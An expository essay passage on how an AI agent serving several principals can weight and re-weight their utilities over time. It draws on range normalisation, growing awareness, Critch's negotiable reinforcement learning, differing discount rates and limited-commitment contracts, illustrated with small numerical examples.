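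Measuring utility ranges over plans can still give different weights from measuring them over outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent will be able to give Ann any utility from 0 to 10, and a 90% chance that it will be able to do the same for Ben. Both ranges are 10 when measured over outcomes. But Ann's expected utility over plans runs from 0 to 1 and Ben's from 0 to 9, so each unit of Ann's utility counts nine times as much as a unit of Ben's in any conflict between them. Using plans therefore compensates Ann for rarely having anything at stake. The consistency proof doesn't settle whether this compensation is fair. Using plans also makes the weights depend on the 10% estimate, and keeping the initial weights would preserve any error in that estimate.

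The widest candidate is the set of all conceivable outcomes. Gonczarowski and Segev say that Dhillon and Mertens assume something close to this, a "universal" set that contains each person's best and worst alternatives. Such a set doesn't shrink, but its extremes can largely determine the weights. Suppose the worst imaginable outcome is worth −90 to Ann and −990 to Ben, while the best remains worth 10 to each. The ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's is then 10, and the agent chooses a. If the two worst values are swapped, the ratio is 0.1 and the agent chooses c. The agent's choice between ordinary holidays would therefore depend on which principal would be hurt more by a catastrophe unrelated to those holidays.

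Other work uses a meaningful reference point instead of a range. Gonczarowski and Segev describe a proposal by Kaneko and Nakamura to measure each person's gain relative to one of the worst states imaginable, such as everybody's death, and multiply the gains together. Fleurbaey and Zuber instead scale utilities so that a little extra consumption at the poverty line is worth the same for everyone. A benchmark like this could give Ann and Ben an exchange rate that stays the same when options vanish, but it requires an agreed poverty line and outcomes that can be described as levels of consumption.

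### An option nobody had thought of

Any reference set can omit an option that is discovered later. Suppose the agent has fixed equal weights and is about to take option a when somebody discovers an option h = (40, 0). The totals are 40 for h, 16 for a, 14 for b, 10 for c and 4 for d. The agent chooses h and leaves Ben with his worst result. A moderate change in the initial weights wouldn't have helped him, since h has the highest weighted total whenever the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's is above 9/35, or about 0.26.

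If the agent renormalises, Ann's range grows from 10 to 40 and her weight falls to a quarter of Ben's. Option b then scores highest, at 1.025, against 1 each for c and h, 0.85 for a and 0.1 for d. This protects Ben but is odd for Ann, who gets 5 instead of 10 because somebody discovered an option that was very good for her. If she had found it herself, she would have been better off not telling the agent.

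Economists and philosophers study a similar problem about beliefs, which they call growing awareness. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for people who discover a possibility they had never considered. A person following the rule assigns some probability to the new possibility and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. An agent that keeps the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's when h turns up follows the same kind of rule. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can also bear on the old possibilities, in which case the ratios between their probabilities should change.

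Whether that objection applies to weights depends on what the weights were for. If the agent used Ann's range to estimate how much she could ever have at stake, h shows that the estimate was far too low, which is a reason to correct it. If the weights came from a common measure, such as euros, h really is worth four times as much to Ann as c is to Ben, and Ben's complaint would be about the distribution, not the measurement.

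The table compares several ways to deal with h, if the agent can use lotteries.

| Response | What the agent does | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep equal weights | h | 40 | 0 |
| Renormalise over all five options | b | 5 | 9 |
| Use a reference set that gave Ann a range of 40 from the start | b | 5 | 9 |
| Count nothing above 10 for either principal | a | 10 | 6 |
| Keep equal weights, but guarantee both what the plan gave them | h with probability 1/3, otherwise b | 16.67 | 6 |
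| Apply the Nash solution again, with the plan as the disagreement point | h with probability 5/21, otherwise b | 13.33 | 6.86 |

A wide reference set works only if it contains something like h. If the agent allows Ann a range of 40 and the new option turns out to be worth 400 to her, it takes that option and Ben gets nothing. If it allows for 400 from the start, Ann's weight is a fortieth of Ben's, so the agent chooses c and she gets nothing, even if no such option ever appears. Ann ordinarily receives less as the agent protects Ben against larger surprises.

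The cap preserves consistency, because the agent still maximises one fixed function of outcomes. But that function no longer represents Ann's preferences. She would rather have an even chance of 40 or nothing than 10 for certain, while the agent values the gamble at 5. The agent would also be indifferent between a and an option worth (40, 6), which is far better for Ann and no worse for Ben.

Under the guarantee, the agent can use h to help Ann without making Ben worse off in expectation. Without lotteries, it would keep a. If the draw selects b, equal weights would still favour h, so to respect the draw the agent must use the ratio 9/35, at which b and h tie, and let the draw break the tie. The guarantee therefore amounts to raising Ben's weight to almost four times Ann's. Guarantees can also block valuable changes. In the earlier example where the agent acquired a tool, a guarantee of 1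 for Ben prevented it from using the tool to give Ann 3.

Reopening the bargain from the existing plan lets both principals gain from h, so neither has a reason to hide it. But it is hard to limit this to options that nobody had foreseen. A principal who would gain from new talks will insist that an option came as a surprise, and the agent may have expected a similar option without knowing the details. Ann might also invent an option that is terrible for Ben, as she could with d, if a new calculation would widen his range. The agent can prevent this by reopening the bargain only when its old weights would select the new option. This condition admits h and excludes options like d, which the agent would never choose.

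### Reasons to honour old weights

Suppose the agent now thinks that different weights would be fairer. Keeping the initial weights would keep it consistent, but switching to new ones would also keep it consistent from today onwards, if it never changed them again. So it needs another reason to prefer the initial weights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several philosophers who think that making a plan can change what it is rational to do later. David Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that serves its concerns best, even when this requires an action it wouldn't otherwise choose. They apply the idea to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before it is time to drink, so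 drinking will gain you nothing. If you can foresee that you won't drink, you can't form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that it is rational to drink if you did well to adopt the plan, a conclusion many people find absurd.

Unlike drinking the toxin, carrying out the plan for the coin toss benefits somebody. Before the toss, both Ann and Ben also wanted an agent that would keep to the plan. Gauthier and McClennen's argument is fairly persuasive here, even for people who wouldn't drink the toxin. It is weaker when d disappears, because it depends on a way of deliberating that was better for both principals, and Ben never stood to gain from an agent that kept equal weights.

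Michael Bratman distinguishes the cases differently. He thinks people have a general reason to keep a plan that has nothing wrong with it, and that they should consider how they will view their choice at the plan's end. Someone who spends this month's retirement savings will regret it, because the temptation passes and the old preference returns. Regret is also a reason for the agent not to keep switching its hotel booking as rooms sell out and become available again. But if d has gone for good, the agent's preference for b won't pass. By its new weights, it would regret keeping to a, so concern about regret doesn't support the original plan. In more recent work, Bratman suggests that people may instead be under some rational pressure to bring their present preferences into line with their plans. An agent that did this would keep its old weights without acting against its preferences.

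A designer can avoid the conflict by building an agent that never recomputes its weights. In a comment on Armstrong's *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy argues that this is the right answer almost by definition, because an agent that designs its successor will normally want it to pursue the agent's current utility function. This is a strong argument for fixing the weights, but it applies at any time. An agent that recomputed its weights yesterday would want to keep the new ones, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the initial weights.

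Armstrong's post shows how much can depend on what the agent freezes. It describes a person who values a long-term reward and a short-term one, such as food or other pleasures, and discounts the short-term one faster. Every turn, the person resets both rewards to their original weights. Freezing the weights for all future turns at the start makes the person consistent, but almost eliminates the short-term reward from later decisions. If the long-term reward keeps 99% of its value each turn and the short-term one keeps 90%, then after 50 turns the short-term reward has less than a hundredth of its original relative weight. Giving both the same discount rate instead makes distant pleasures count for far too much in long-term plans.

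Armstrong also considers having the person look at how they usually divide their life between the two rewards, then adopt a consistent reward function that produces roughly the same balance more efficiently. In the coin example, an agent that bargains after every toss gives Ann and Ben an expected 1 each. Fixed equal weights preserve that balance and give them an expected 1.5 each. A designer using this approach would have to know which circumstances are typical, and could turn out to be wrong when an option like h appears.

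## Changes of weight agreed in advance

An agent with fixed weights never wants to deviate from its plan, but the proof assumes that Ann, Ben and the agent agree on all probabilities. If Ann and Ben disagree, the plans they would both choose at the start change the weights as evidence comes in. The weights may also have to change if the principals discount the future differently, or if one of them can leave. These changes don't make the agent inconsistent, provided the original plan includes the rule for making them.

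### Betting on what the agent will see

Suppose the agent is about to receive a cake to allocate between Ann and Ben. The whole cake is worth 1 to either of them, and half is worth 0.5. Ann is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green. If they agree that whoever is right gets the whole cake, each expects 0.9. If the agent instead resets to equal weights when the cake arrives and cuts it in half, each gets 0.5.

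Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the general rule behind this. Ann judges a plan *P* by her own probabilities, and Ben judges it by his. The geometrical argument still applies, so a Pareto-optimal plan maximises

w_A E_A(U_A | *P*) + w_B E_B(U_B | *P*)

for some pair of initial weights. Now let *o* be something the agent might observe, to which Ann gives probability p_A(*o*) and Ben gives p_B(*o*). The sum splits into one part for each possible observation, and the part for *o* is

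w_A p_A(*o*) E_A(U_A | *P*, *o*) + w_B p_B(*o*) E_B(U_B | *P*, *o*).

The plan's instructions for what to do after *o* affect only this part, so the best plan makes this part as large as possible. After seeing *o*, the agent therefore maximises a weighted sum in which each principal's weight is their initial weight multiplied by the probability they gave to *o*. After a series of observations, the agent instead multiplies each initial weight by the probability that principal gave to the whole series, taking the agent's own actions as given.

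If the initial weights are equal and the cake is red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1 and Ann gets the cake. If Ann and Ben had agreed on how likely each colour was, both weights would have changed by the same factor and their ratio would have stayed the same. Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum is therefore the special case in which the principals share the same beliefs.

In this version of the example, an agent with fixed equal weights values every division of the cake equally, so it could happen to break the tie by colour and do just as well. Critch and Russell rule this out by making half a cake worth 20 and a whole one 30. The bet is then worth 27 to each principal, and an equal split is worth 20. With fixed weights, the agent always halves the cake if each principal has more than a third of the total weight. If one has less than a third, that principal gets nothing. No fixed weights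 give both principals 27, even if the agent breaks ties by colour.

The weights can also change without affecting the decision. If Ann and Ben start with equal weights and are equally sure of opposite predictions, then with these numbers the agent gives one of them the whole cake only when both are more than two thirds sure. Otherwise it cuts the cake in half, whatever its colour.

The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule. The agent acts as if a hidden coin had decided between two worlds, one where Ann's beliefs are true and her utility is the right one to maximise, and one where the same holds for Ben. The weights act as its probabilities for the two worlds. Critch calls the coin a fiction, since evidence about cakes is not evidence about whose wishes matter. But he suggests someone who reasoned this way might feel as if they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

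Small disagreements between principals' forecasts can add up to large differences in weight. Suppose Ann thinks that it rains on 60% of days and Ben thinks 50%. After 100 days, 60 of them wet, Ann's weight has grown to about 7.5 times Ben's. After a year with the same share of wet days, it is more than 1,500 times his, and Ben has almost no influence on the agent's choices.

### The grid experiment

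Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind. It moves around FrozenLake, a grid they modified to contain two sorts of goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that one move in five ends on the wrong square. The agent always knows its position. The researchers computed its policy in advance for a sample of 331 pairs of weights.

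In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight successes in a row raised it almost sixfold. The agent then turned and went to goal 1. In a slippery world, its first move failed. Principal 1 had considered failure impossible, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

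Desai and colleagues also asked how the losing principal's expectations would change as the agent acted. They ran 100 simulations from each position the agent reached, assuming the world was as the loser believed it to be. Principal 2 expected a good result until the agent turned, when its expectations fell sharply. Principal 1 lost hope after one slip. Critch and Russell accordingly hope that such contracts will appeal to both sides, provided the principals are still willing to honour the contract once its bets have been settled.

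The experiment confirms, on one small grid, that the algorithm does what the theorem requires, but it doesn't test whether people would accept the arrangement. In a published review of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, one referee doubted that they would, because people often prefer a fairer outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. The same referee thought it impractical to assume that the agent knows the principals' beliefs.

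The rule can still give a principal a reason to lie about his beliefs, although another referee thought that it removes any such reason because a principal gains by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose Ann and Ben both think that the cake is 90% likely to be red, and half a cake is again worth 0.5. If Ben claims to be 91% sure, his weight is slightly higher than Ann's when the cake is red, so he gets all of it. This raises his expected share from 0.5 to 0.9.

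### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Ann and Ben both like the bet on the cake, but only because at least one of them is wrong about it. Mongin argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) that agreement of this sort gives no reason to choose what people agree on. In his example, everybody in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in enough trade to end it. The others love the old way of life and expect only a little extra convenience. Mongin thinks an organisation that funds bridges should not treat their agreement as a reason to build.

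His formal case has the same structure as the cake. One person thinks an event is more likely than not and prefers outcome *c* to outcome *c′*. The other thinks it is less likely than not and prefers *c′* to *c*. Suppose one act leads to *c* if the event happens and *c′* if it doesn't, and a second act does the reverse. Both people prefer the first act, but their reasons for preferring it conflict.

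Mongin considers respecting unanimity only where people agree on both probabilities and utilities, but finds that even shared probabilities can mislead. Two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and few white ones, and neither sees the other's ball. Both say the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer should conclude that they drew two white balls, an even number. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would change their minds too. Critch's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

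*No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a milder restriction. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is a single set of probabilities under which everyone would prefer it. The cake bet fails this test because, if red has probability *p*, Ann expects *p* of the cake and Ben expects 1 − *p*, and these can't both be more than 0.5.

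Many deals between people with different beliefs still pass the test. Gilboa and colleagues describe a computer scientist who is 90% sure that her start-up will make $10 million but can't afford to risk the $1 million it needs. An investor who thinks the chance is 30% puts up the money for half the profit. The deal would suit both of them if they shared either belief, because it moves risk to someone who can bear it. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, in *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, set a stricter test, under which everyone must prefer the change according to each person's beliefs. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue instead that the original test may be too narrow for people who don't have precise probabilities.

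Critch's practical reply to such worries is that principals who can't bet through a shared agent miss out on gains they expect, so they have less reason to share one. He is thinking partly of countries that might otherwise race to build separate AI systems. The reply has some force, because Mongin's argument shows only that agreement on a bet gives an outsider no reason to endorse it. Principals who understand that they are betting may still instruct their agent to settle the bet.

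However, the bet can produce less in total than cutting the cake. When half a cake is worth 20, cutting it produces a total of 40, while the bet produces 30 whatever the colour. Ann and Ben together expect 54 from the bet, which is 24 more than it can produce. An agent that knows more than its principals could often predict this. In that case, Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, calls the result socially suboptimal and concludes that the parties should try to agree on probabilities first. If they succeed, fixed weights are enough.

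None of this justifies the agent in bargaining again after the coin toss. Ann and Ben agree that the coin is fair, so their shared preference for the original plan passes all of these tests.

### Different discount rates

Principals can also differ in patience. Suppose again that Ann halves the value of a benefit for each year's delay and Ben doesn't mind waiting. The agent has one unit of effort this year and one next year, each worth 1 to whoever receives it. Splitting each year's effort equally gives Ann 0.75 and Ben 1. Giving Ann nine tenths of this year's effort and Ben everything else raises these to 0.9 and 1.1.

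The plan is rather like the cake bet, with years in place of colours, but neither Ann nor Ben has to be mistaken. That is why Gilboa and colleagues accept trade based on different tastes. The plan requires Ann's weight to fall relative to Ben's by next year. If the agent restored equal weights then and split the effort, Ben would get 0.6 instead of 1.1.

Pitis gives an example where restoring the weights leads to the worst possible result. An agent serves two parties, one that values play and one that values work. The first values a day of play at 0.5 and multiplies that value by 0.5 for each day of delay. The second values a day of work at 0.3 and multiplies that value by 0.9 for each day of delay.

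| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it resets both weights to 1, faces the same table and plays again, so it plays every day.

The agent can avoid the inconsistency by multiplying each party's weight by that party's discount factor after every step. Tomorrow, play will have a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9, so a day of play will be worth 0.25 and a day of work 0.27. The agent starts work as planned and never goes back to play, because the gap widens every day. Pitis proves that an aggregate preference that ignores history can't be dynamically consistent if discount factors may differ. The proof assumes expected utility, indifference wherever all the parties are indifferent,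 and two technical conditions. The aggregate preference can be consistent if its weights depend on history, and the agent then has to remember only one extra number for each party.

Economists had reached similar results. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018) cites Jackson and Yariv's result that a group with constant weights and different discount rates must be either dictatorial or inconsistent. Alcalá shows that the efficient plan for a group that shares consumption and savings updates the members' weights. Each member's new weight is the old weight times the member's discount factor, divided by the weighted average of the discount factors. Under this rule, work and play go from a half each to about 0.64 and 0.36 after one step. The group becomes more patient because its average discount factor rises from 0.7 towards 0.9.

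*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies the same problem for AI agents that serve several principals. It finds that identifying the best strategy is computationally hard even among those that don't adapt to history in this way. But it gives an efficient algorithm for finding the strategy that maximises the principals' total discounted payoff.

The patient party eventually gets nearly everything, as in Armstrong's example of long-term and short-term rewards. Pitis regards this as a serious objection to full consistency, because the initial preferences would apply forever, and later generations shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. One proposed compromise resets the weights every *N* steps. Another, called historical discounting, mixes a little of the original weights back in at every step.

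Pitis tests the second on someone whose taste gradually changes from constant play to an occasional day off. With no mixing, the agent plays once and then works for ever, which is worth 3.20 by the standards of the first day. With one tenth mixed in at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. That is worth 3.105 by the same standards, only about 3% less, and it takes later preferences into account. An agent can announce such a schedule in advance so that it surprises nobody. But the schedule is a concession to people who aren't present on the first day, and those who are present would vote against it.

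### Principals who can leave

So far we have assumed that neither principal can leave. If one can, the best plan may have to raise that principal's weight at some point to prevent that. Economists call this problem limited commitment and have studied it mostly among people who insure one another informally. Narayana Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996) is an early treatment.

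Suppose Ann and Ben are farmers and the agent redistributes their harvests, which can't be stored. Each year a fair coin toss decides which of them harvests three sacks of grain and which harvests one. Each farmer's utility for a year is the logarithm of the number of sacks they eat, and both value next year's utility at two thirds of this year's. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of these utilities divides the grain in the ratio of the weights, so with equal weights each farmer gets two sacks.

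Before the first harvest, both people would agree to share equally. But whoever harvests three sacks would then rather keep them and farm alone from then on. So the agent can plan to leave that person with about 2.30 sacks and the other with 1.70, which is just enough to make staying as good as leaving. The ratio of the weights is then 1.36 to 1 in favour of the person with the larger harvest. It stays the same if that person has the larger harvest again next year, and reverses if the other person does. The plan preserves about nine tenths of the benefit of equal sharing.

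*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (2002), by Ethan Ligon, Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall, describes the general rule for changing the weights. Each situation has a range of weight ratios at which everyone is willing to stay. If last year's ratio is in this year's range, it doesn't change. Otherwise it moves to the nearest end of the range. Albert Marcet and Ramon Marimon's *Recursive Contracts* gives a method for computing such plans. Whenever a principal would otherwise leave, the agent raises that principal's weight just enough to keep them and carries the new weight forward. If the agent later solves the problem again from the new weights, it gets the rest of the same plan, but going back to the old weights would break the promise that persuaded the principal to stay.

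Moving the weights only as far as necessary changes them much less than bargaining again would. A new Nash bargain gives both sides a gain over their fallbacks, so the lucky farmer would get more than 2.30 sacks every time and the two would share less of their risk. The same is true of Yeung and Petrosyan's two investors, whose weights moved to the midpoint of the acceptable range in each period (0.49, 0.38 and 0.60). Moving only as far as necessary would give 0.49, 0.43 and 0.55 if those ranges stayed the same, but the earlier ranges depend partly on the later weights, so the exact figures would differ.

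Ligon, Thomas and Worrall tested their limited-commitment model on household survey data from three Indian villages. If weights were fixed, a household's consumption would follow the village total regardless of the household's own income, but earlier studies had found that own income did affect consumption. The model could fully explain how households' consumption responded to their income over time, but not how consumption was distributed across households.

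In *Household Intertemporal Behaviour* (2007), Maurizio Mazzocco tested whether the weights within couples are fixed. If spouses can commit, they set their weights when they form the household, and later changes in their bargaining positions shouldn't affect how the household spreads its spending over time. Using data from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, Mazzocco strongly rejected this prediction. The result is evidence that the weights in real households move, but weaker evidence about the rule by which they move, since couples who bargained afresh every year would also fail the test.

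An artificial agent may face the same constraint if its principals can cancel the service. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) considers a wealth manager and a client whose interests both affect what a system of AI agents recommends. Each must do at least as well as with a reference service. Above these floors, a declared weight sets how much the manager's interests count relative to the client's. If only the client's interests were counted, the manager's would still affect which alternatives are offered and how much review a case receives.

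Limited commitment also gives principals a reason to improve their outside options. If Ann finds a better job elsewhere, the agent may have to raise her weight, even if she never takes it. She may therefore spend time and money looking for one, which helps neither Ben nor the partnership. If Ann and Ben can bind themselves to stay, both may want to do so at the start.

### Trading weight

Ann and Ben might also exchange weight directly. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a post about bargaining, begins with an example that uses money. Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, which she can exchange for a cent each and he for $10 million each. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give each of them half the tokens, because neither solution depends on the scale of each person's payoffs. Alice and Bob would both do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice, and the post suggests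 splitting the $1 billion equally. A commenter objects that an equal split gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate.

Where money isn't available, the post suggests that principals could compensate each other with weight. It interprets Critch's rule as a series of bets in which principals stake influence over the agent's later decisions. Critch and Russell suggest that a principal could share information in return for a larger weight.

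In the coin example, a new Nash bargain after the toss gives Ann less weight than Ben in state 1, where she benefits most, and more in state 2. Before the toss, she could offer Ben some of her weight in state 2 for some of his in state 1. Both would gain, and they could keep trading until their weights are equal in both states and each expects 1.5 instead of 1.

If the principals have the same beliefs and discount rates and none of them can leave, they then have nothing left to trade, because the plan is already Pareto optimal. If Ann and Ben have different beliefs, they run out of trades when the weights follow Critch's rule. A market in weights is therefore a way for principals to find the changes in weight they would have wanted in a complete plan, not a separate reason for the weights to change.

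Trading weight may not work very well. The value of weight depends on the decisions it will affect, so Ann can't judge that value without predicting which conflicts lie ahead. If she trades away most of her weight for an early advantage and a much better option then turns up for Ben, she has little left to protect her interests.

### Telling an agreed change from a recomputation

These rules differ from the ones that cause trouble in that the principals could have written the change into the first plan, and every one of them would have accepted it then, given what they would get if the weights stayed fixed.

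| Change | Could they have written it in? | Would all have accepted it? |
|---|---|---|
| More weight for whoever predicted the cake's colour | Yes | Yes: 0.9 each instead of 0.5 |
| Less weight for Ann next year, because she discounts more | Yes | Yes: (0.9, 1.1) instead of (0.75, 1) |
| More weight for a farmer who would otherwise leave | Yes | Yes: otherwise the sharing ends |
| A new Nash bargain after the coin toss | Yes | No: both expect 1 instead of 1.5 |
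| New ranges when d = (4, 0) disappears for good | Yes, if they foresaw it | No: Ann gets 5 instead of 10 |
| New ranges each time d comes and goes, with a fee per swap | Yes, if they foresaw it | No: both lose 0.2 per round |

The first question rules out few changes of weight, since almost any foreseeable event can be included in a plan. The second question therefore decides most cases. Its answer depends on the reason for a change, not the resulting behaviour, so the same act can pass in one case and fail in another.

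In the example where the agent switches from a = (10, 6) to b = (5, 9) when d disappears, suppose Ann and Ben have settled on a lottery with a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of b, worth (8, 7.2). They then find that Ann thinks d has a 40% chance of disappearing, while Ben thinks it has an 80% chance. If they agree instead that the agent will take a if d stays and b if it disappears, Ann still expects 8 and Ben now expects 8.4. With a small adjustment in Ann's favour, both would expect more than the lottery gives them. The agent then switches from a to b exactly when range normalisation would have made it switch, but it is following its plan. This agreement is a pure bet, and Gilboa and colleagues would not count it as an improvement.

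Designers will often be unable to get every principal's actual consent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that the law has long struggled with trustees, lawyers and directors who owe duties to several principals, and that one solution is to get everyone's agreement. For a popular AI system, that could mean thousands or millions of people, which would be highly impractical if not impossible. Without that agreement, a designer would have to judge what the principals would have accepted, which requires knowing their beliefs, patience and alternatives. People who become principals later can't have accepted anything at the start.
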